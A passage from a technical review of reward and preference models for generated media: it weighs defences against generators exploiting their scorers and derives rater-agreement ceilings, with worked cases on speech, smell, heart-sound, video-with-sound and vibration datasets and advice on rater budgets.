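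| Agreement among metrics | Removes pairs on which the metrics conflict | None | Favourable for GenSR-Pref, but the test was probably small |
| Sturdier reward model | Makes artefacts less rewarding | 10,000 emotion labels for RRPO | Listeners found RRPO more natural than DiffRO |
| Fresh comparisons | Tests the generator's current outputs | 200 per round for the call-centre voice | One round of three beat the original, by a margin that could be chance |

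Of these defences, a KL penalty requires the fewest resources and is the easiest to combine with the others. But it penalizes any departure from the original generator, whether the change is a better melody or a mouth click. If the reward model favours clicks, a strong penalty reduces them but also limits improvement.

Early stopping has the same weakness, and it works only if someone can tell when to stop. A second automatic score may help, as the falling text-match score did in MusicRL, but listeners have to judge whether the music is still improving.

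Requiring several metrics to agree is attractive when human labels are scarce, provided the metrics fail in different ways. TuneJury and the CLAP score share an encoder, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between a quality predictor and a speech recognizer. Music is also harder to check than repaired speech. Software can test whether a repaired recording keeps its words and speaker, but no equivalent test exists for whether a melody is dull.

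Making a reward model more robust protects best against weaknesses that its designers can simulate in training. Mixup and adversarial examples make the score change more smoothly, but they provide no information about how people would judge a sound that neither the designers nor the raters have heard.

Tjandra and colleagues tested a way to use Audiobox Aesthetics without optimizing a generator against it. They scored every clip in the generator's training data for production quality and added the score to that clip's text prompt. After training, they prompted the generator with a high score. It had learned what high-scoring recordings sound like without searching for new sounds that the scorer would overrate.

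Listeners preferred the resulting music to that of an ordinary generator. When the prompt asked for a score at the 75th percentile of the training data, the share who preferred it was 46 percentage points larger than the share who preferred the ordinary version. Asking for the 90th percentile cut that margin to 25 points. For speech, the 90th percentile worked better, with a margin of 35 points compared with 28 for the 75th. Choosing the best target therefore still requires a listening test.

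Only fresh human comparisons provide new information about sounds the generator has just learned to make. *AuraSE* (2026), a speech enhancer, draws new preference pairs from the model as it changes, so the pairs stay relevant to its current outputs. Having people judge new pairs is affordable on a small scale. SpeechJudge's annotation cost 28 cents per judgement, and 200 comparisons at that rate would cost $56.

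Those 200 comparisons can train the next version, but showing whether it is better than the last one takes a separate blind test between the two. With 200 votes, that test has a margin of error of about 7 percentage points. The second round of DPO on the call-centre voice has an expected win rate of 56% over the original, which would be slightly too low for a clear result.

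## Rater agreement as a ceiling: speech, smell and heart sounds

A preference model whose scores correlate at 0.55 with people's ratings may be almost perfect or quite poor. Noise in the ratings lowers the correlation even for a good model, so the figure is hard to interpret without knowing what correlation a perfect model would reach on the same ratings. Developers can often estimate this ceiling for speech from a single listening test, but ratings are scarcer for smells, heart sounds, vibrations and video with sound, and the ceiling is often unknown or misjudged.

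### Deriving the ceiling

Suppose each clip's average rating is its true quality plus noise. True quality here means the average that an unlimited number of similar raters would give. A perfect model outputs exactly that number. Its covariance with the average rating equals the variance of true quality, because the noise is unrelated to quality and adds nothing. Dividing by the two standard deviations, as in any correlation, gives

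ceiling = √(true variance / observed variance)

The observed variance is the true variance plus a noise term, which is the noise variance of one rating divided by the number of raters. In the invented example below, the true variance is 0.5 and the noise variance is 1.0 per rater. The last column shows a measured correlation of 0.55 divided by the ceiling. This ratio estimates the model's correlation with true quality if the model's errors are unrelated to the raters' noise.

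| Raters per clip | Observed variance | Ceiling | Correlation with true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.58 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.67 |
| 16 | 0.56 | 0.94 | 0.58 |

A noise variance of 1.0 is realistic. *MOSNet* (2019), which introduced a MOS predictor for converted voices, used data with four ratings per utterance. The ratings had a standard deviation above 1 for about half of the utterances, but listeners were still consistent about whole systems.

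The ceiling also depends on how much the clips differ. If the true variance in the example were 0.1, as it might be for clips from a single generator, four raters would give a ceiling of 0.53 instead of 0.82. The calculation used for MusicRL gives the corresponding ceiling for pairwise choices.

The ceiling can be high even when the raters answered the wrong question, because the formula counts any bias they share as true quality, including the one in MUSHRA tests of synthetic voices. It also counts sincere differences in taste as noise. *MOS-Bench* (2024), a collection of speech-quality datasets, similarly notes that listeners may have good reasons to disagree when their ratings vary widely.

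### ρ-Perfect

The derivation assumed that every clip has equally noisy ratings. In practice, listeners may agree about a badly distorted clip and disagree about a slightly odd one, and some clips have more ratings than others. Cumlin (2026), in *Rho-Perfect*, allows for both:

1. For each clip, calculate the variance of its ratings and divide by the number of ratings. Ratings of 4, 4, 4, 4 and 4 give 0, while 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5 give 0.5.
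2. Average these values over all clips to estimate the noise variance.
3. Subtract the result from the variance of the clips' average ratings, which leaves an estimate of the true variance.
4. Divide that by the variance of the average ratings and take the square root.

The result, ρ-Perfect, can be tested by comparing its square with the correlation between two independent panels' average ratings. The panels have only true quality in common, so their averages should correlate at the ratio of true variance to observed variance, which is the ceiling squared. A correlation of 0.64 between panels therefore implies a ceiling of 0.80. This means a perfect model correlates with a panel better than a second panel of the same size does.

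Cumlin knew of no public dataset that people had rated twice, so he split the raters of each of four datasets into halves and used the ratings from one half to predict their correlation with the ratings from the other. The table also shows a common shortcut, which correlates the average ratings from a random half of a panel with those from the whole panel.

| Dataset | Actual correlation between halves | ρ-Perfect squared | Shortcut |
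|---|---|---|---|
| BVCC (speech) | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.89 |
| MovieLens (films) | 0.73 | 0.72 | 0.88 |
| SOMOS (speech) | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.72 |
| MERP (emotion in music) | 0.50 | 0.48 | 0.81 |

ρ-Perfect came close every time. The shortcut gave figures that were too high, probably because the same ratings appear on both sides of the comparison. SOMOS has about 18 ratings per clip and BVCC only eight, yet SOMOS is much less reliable, so its clips must differ little in quality compared with how much its listeners disagree.

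The two halves of a test share the same instructions and selection of clips, so comparing them can't show whether a new test would agree as well. Cumlin also reports that the noise in the two halves had a covariance below 10⁻¹⁸. Real ratings would hardly ever give a value that close to zero, so the figure probably reflects the way he computed it and is little help in judging whether the raters' errors were independent.

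Cumlin then applied the method to DNSMOS Pro, a model that predicts MOS, using 2,500 speech clips with five ratings each. The last column is again the model's correlation divided by the ceiling.

| Clips | Model's correlation | Ceiling | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.92 |
| Band-pass filtered | 0.93 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Clean | 0.62 | 0.82 | 0.76 |
| Distorted in bursts | 0.39 | 0.70 | 0.56 |

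On clips with bursts of distortion, the low correlation comes partly from unreliable ratings, but the model would still do poorly with perfect ones. Clean speech has the same problem to a lesser degree.

Cumlin recommends at least 50 items with at least three ratings each. Several speech datasets in *MOS-Bench* fall short of three, averaging two or fewer ratings per clip.

### Two smell datasets

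In smell research, a different formula for the ceiling led to a doubtful conclusion. *Can Transformers Smell Like Humans?* (Taleb, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2024) tested how well three models could predict people's descriptions of a smell from its chemistry. In the Keller dataset, 55 people rated 480 molecules on 23 scales, such as "sweet", "burnt" and "pleasantness". In the Sagar dataset, three people rated 160 odours on 15 scales. The researchers fitted a linear formula to each model's output to predict the group's average rating. The table shows the correlations, averaged over the scales.

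| Model | Based on | Keller | Sagar |
|---|---|---|---|
| MoLFormer | Chemical structures, with no smell data | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Open-POM | About 5,000 molecules described by experts | 0.22 | 0.29 |
| DAM | 15 chemical properties | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Published ceiling | | 0.28 | 0.70 |

To estimate the ceiling, Taleb and colleagues correlated each person's ratings with the group's average, then averaged those correlations. They concluded that the models were fairly close to the ceiling on Keller but had room to improve on Sagar.

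Their estimate describes how closely one person's ratings follow the group's average. The models had to predict the average itself, which with 55 people is far less noisy than one person's ratings, so 0.28 is not a limit on the models' performance. The estimate also compares each person's ratings with an average that includes them. This hardly matters with 55 people, but in a group of three, each person supplies a third of the average. Three people who rated at random would produce a "ceiling" of √(1/3), or 0.58.

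A rough correction is possible if everyone's ratings are equally noisy. Let s be the share of the variance in one person's ratings that reflects true quality, K the number of people, and r the published ceiling. Then

r² = s + (1 − s)/K, and the ceiling for the group's average is √(s/r²)

The value of s is about 0.06 for Keller and 0.24 for Sagar, which gives ceilings of about 0.88 and 0.69. People in the Keller study agreed far less with one another, but an average over 55 of them is still more reliable than an average over Sagar's three raters. The best model therefore reached about a quarter of its ceiling on Keller and half on Sagar, which reverses the published conclusion. These figures are approximate because the correction starts from averages over many scales.

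The same correlation is a different fraction of the ceiling in each dataset. On Keller, a correlation of 0.25 is 89% of the published ceiling but 28% of the corrected one. On Sagar, it is 36% of either ceiling.

Pleasantness is the most relevant scale for a preference model. Its published ceiling on the Keller data is 0.52. After correction, the ceiling is about 0.97 for predicting the group's average rating and 0.51 for predicting one person's rating. A model could learn almost exactly which smells people like on average and still often be wrong about what one person likes.

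Taleb and colleagues also used two datasets in which people rated how similar two smells were. MoLFormer's correlations with the average ratings were 0.64 and 0.66, without being fitted to them. Similarity ratings may be easier to predict than descriptions of smells, or they may be less noisy. The study reports no ceiling for these datasets, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

### Two cardiologists and sixty heartbeats

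Far fewer people can judge a heart sound than can rate a smell. In *Diffusion-Based Heart Sound Generation*, Bao, Bi and colleagues (2026) asked two cardiologists whether each of 60 four-second clips was normal, and whether it sounded like a heart without obvious artefacts. Forty clips were real and 20 were generated, with each group split evenly between the normal and abnormal classes.

| | Cardiologist A | Cardiologist B |
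|---|---|---|
| Real clips judged plausible | 38 of 40 | 38 of 40 |
| Generated clips judged plausible | 17 of 20 | 16 of 20 |
| Real abnormal clips recognised | 5 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Real normal clips recognised | 19 of 20 | 18 of 20 |

Two raters are enough to show that most of the generator's output isn't obviously broken. But both missed at least three-quarters of the real abnormal clips, which revealed a problem with the task. The labels describe whole recordings, and a murmur may be absent from a given four-second clip. A reward model trained on these judgements would learn to call nearly everything normal.

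The clips contain some information that the cardiologists missed. A classifier recognised 87% of the abnormal clips in a larger test set, although it may have relied partly on differences between recording devices. Where an independent fact such as a diagnosis exists, rater agreement does not limit how accurate a model can be.

Bao and colleagues planned to report how well two cardiologists agreed about plausibility, but they give only separate totals, which aren't enough to work out the agreement. Cardiologist A rejected three generated clips and cardiologist B rejected four. They agreed on 19 of 20 clips if A's three were among B's four, but on only 13 if there was no overlap, which is fewer than the 14 expected by chance. The totals also don't establish that generated clips sound worse than real ones, because the difference between the two kinds of clip could be due to chance for each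 cardiologist.

Having these two people rate more clips would give a more precise measure of their agreement, but the study would need more cardiologists to show whether the profession shares their opinion. Bao and colleagues fairly describe it as a pilot "sanity check".

### Video with sound

For video with sound, developers could train on several automatic scores, but each covered only part of what viewers experience. Huang, Tu and colleagues (2026) argue in *VA-Judger* that such scores reward incoherent clips. A clip can score well on synchronization while showing the wrong event, or on picture quality while the sound has the wrong mood.

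The dataset contains about 10,300 human comparisons, most of them between two clips that the same generator made from the same prompt. On 1,150 test pairs, seven standard scores each matched the human preference only 50–57% of the time, and the better of two ways of combining them reached 59%. Audiobox Aesthetics matched it 50% of the time overall and 44% of the time on pairs from commercial generators.

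VA-Judger, a version of Qwen3-Omni trained partly on these human choices, reached 68% accuracy. It was right on 76% of pairs with an obvious difference in quality, 66% of pairs from a single familiar generator, and 63% of pairs from the commercial generators.

It is unclear how much better a perfect model would do, because Huang and colleagues don't report how many people judged each pair or how often they agreed. By the calculation used for MusicRL, 66% would be close to the limit if two annotators agreed on 60% of the single-generator pairs. If they agreed on 80%, the limit would be at least 80%. Collecting second and third ratings for a few hundred pairs would have narrowed this range.

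The evidence that VA-Judger is a useful reward is stronger. Huang and colleagues used it to train LTX-2, a video generator, and compared the result with the original and with OmniNFT, a version trained on separate scores. Twenty adults each chose among the three versions for 200 prompts, and they picked the VA-Judger version 62% of the time, OmniNFT 28% and the original 10%.

The preferred version, VA-Judger's, did worst on DeSync, an automatic measure of timing errors, scoring 0.59 against 0.43 for the original generator and 0.23 for OmniNFT. Huang and colleagues suspect that OmniNFT had exploited DeSync, which was part of its reward. But the VA-Judger version also did worse than the original, so its timing may have worsened while other qualities improved. A human test of timing alone could settle this. *SyncReward* (2026), which presents a reward for synchronization, tells raters to judge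 only synchronization and to ignore picture quality and loudness.

### Touch

Vibrations have waveforms, as sounds do, but each rater has to hold the device that produces them. In *Sound2Hap*, Li and Seifi (2026) used four existing algorithms to turn each of 1,000 everyday sounds, such as footsteps and barking, into vibrations. Thirty-four people felt the vibrations between finger and thumb and rated from 0 to 100 how well each one matched its sound. Each of the 4,000 sound–vibration pairs received two ratings.

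Pitch Matching had the highest average score, 62.6, followed by HapticGen at 57.0. But Pitch Matching scored highest on only 403 of the sounds, and Li and Seifi conclude that the best algorithm depends on the sound. This is plausible, but two ratings are too few to establish it for individual sounds. If Pitch Matching were 6 points better than HapticGen on every sound, and a single rating were typically off by 20 points, noise would still put HapticGen ahead on about 38% of the sounds. The averages for types of sound are more reliable evidence because each is based on 20 clips.

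The ratings were still good enough to train a generator. One version learned to reproduce the highest-rated vibration for each sound, and another learned from all four vibrations, weighted by rating. Fifteen people rated both versions above a baseline that used the best algorithm for each type of sound. As with CMI-RM's pseudo-labels, some of the errors in the ratings probably cancelled out in training.

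Agreement among people matters less when a device has only one user. *Vibrotactile Preference Learning* (2026) uses comparisons to personalise vibrations, and takes the model's uncertainty into account when collecting those comparisons. How consistently the user answers limits how well such a model can predict their preferences.

### More raters or more items?

For training data, rating more items usually helps more than collecting more ratings per item. In *DNN No-Reference PSTN Speech Quality Prediction*, Mittag, Cutler and colleagues (2020) trained a model to predict the quality of phone calls. They started with 2,500 recordings and four ratings each, then doubled either the recordings or the ratings per recording. Both helped, but doubling the recordings helped more for the same total number of ratings. New recordings added new speakers and faults, while extra ratings only made existing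 labels more precise.

In a separate experiment, accuracy rose fastest over the first three ratings per recording and was still rising at eight. Mittag and colleagues warn that the balance could change with other amounts of data. For their full dataset, they collected five ratings for each training recording and 30 for each test recording.

For test data, the answer depends on what the test has to show. If the aim is to find which of two systems is better on average, the measured difference has an error variance of roughly

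V_items/N + V_noise/(N × K) + V_people/R

N is the number of items, K the number of ratings per item and R the number of different raters. V_items is how much the true difference varies between items, V_people is how much raters' overall preferences vary, and V_noise is the remaining random error. A budget of 1,000 ratings fixes N × K and therefore the middle term, but spreading the ratings over more items shrinks the first term. If V_items is 0.5, V_noise is 1.0 and V_people is 0, the standard error is 0.039 for 1,000 items with one rating each and 0.077 for 100 items with ten ratings each.

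Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) found the same pattern for machine translation in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability*. Rating each document once gave a more stable ranking of systems than rating half as many documents twice. Riley and colleagues also recommend giving all the systems' versions of a document to the same rater, so that a harsh rater lowers every system's scores.

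But more items don't help with the last term, which depends on the number of different people. A thousand sentences rated by three people would still reflect just their tastes. In *Rethinking MUSHRA* (2024), the study of Hindi and Tamil voices, adding listeners helped more than adding sentences when there were fewer than 40 of each.

Measuring how raters' opinions differ takes more raters per item. In *Forest vs Tree*, Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025) simulated budgets from 100 to 50,000 ratings, using data on toxic comments, chatbot safety and job-related tweets. The smallest budget that reliably separated two models almost always used more than ten raters per item, and for every dataset 1,000 ratings were enough on at least one measure. In a later summary, *Building better AI benchmarks*, Korn and Welty (2026) explain that adding items is generally better for checking a model against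 the majority's choice, while adding raters is better for capturing the range of opinion.

Even those numbers may be too low. When *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) accounted for each rater's habits across items in the chatbot data, the best number of raters per item for one error measure rose from 40 to 100.

A test of a reward model on single clips also needs enough ratings per clip to estimate the ceiling and keep it reasonably high. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings by language models, chooses the number with a small pilot. If two people's ratings of the same drawing correlate at s, the number of raters needed is

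k = 3(1 − s)/s, rounded up

This makes true variance 75% of the variance in the average rating, for a ceiling of 0.87. The invented example at the start of this section has an s of one third and needs six raters. Using the rough values of s from the two smell datasets, Sagar would have needed ten people instead of three, while Keller would have needed 46 and had 55.
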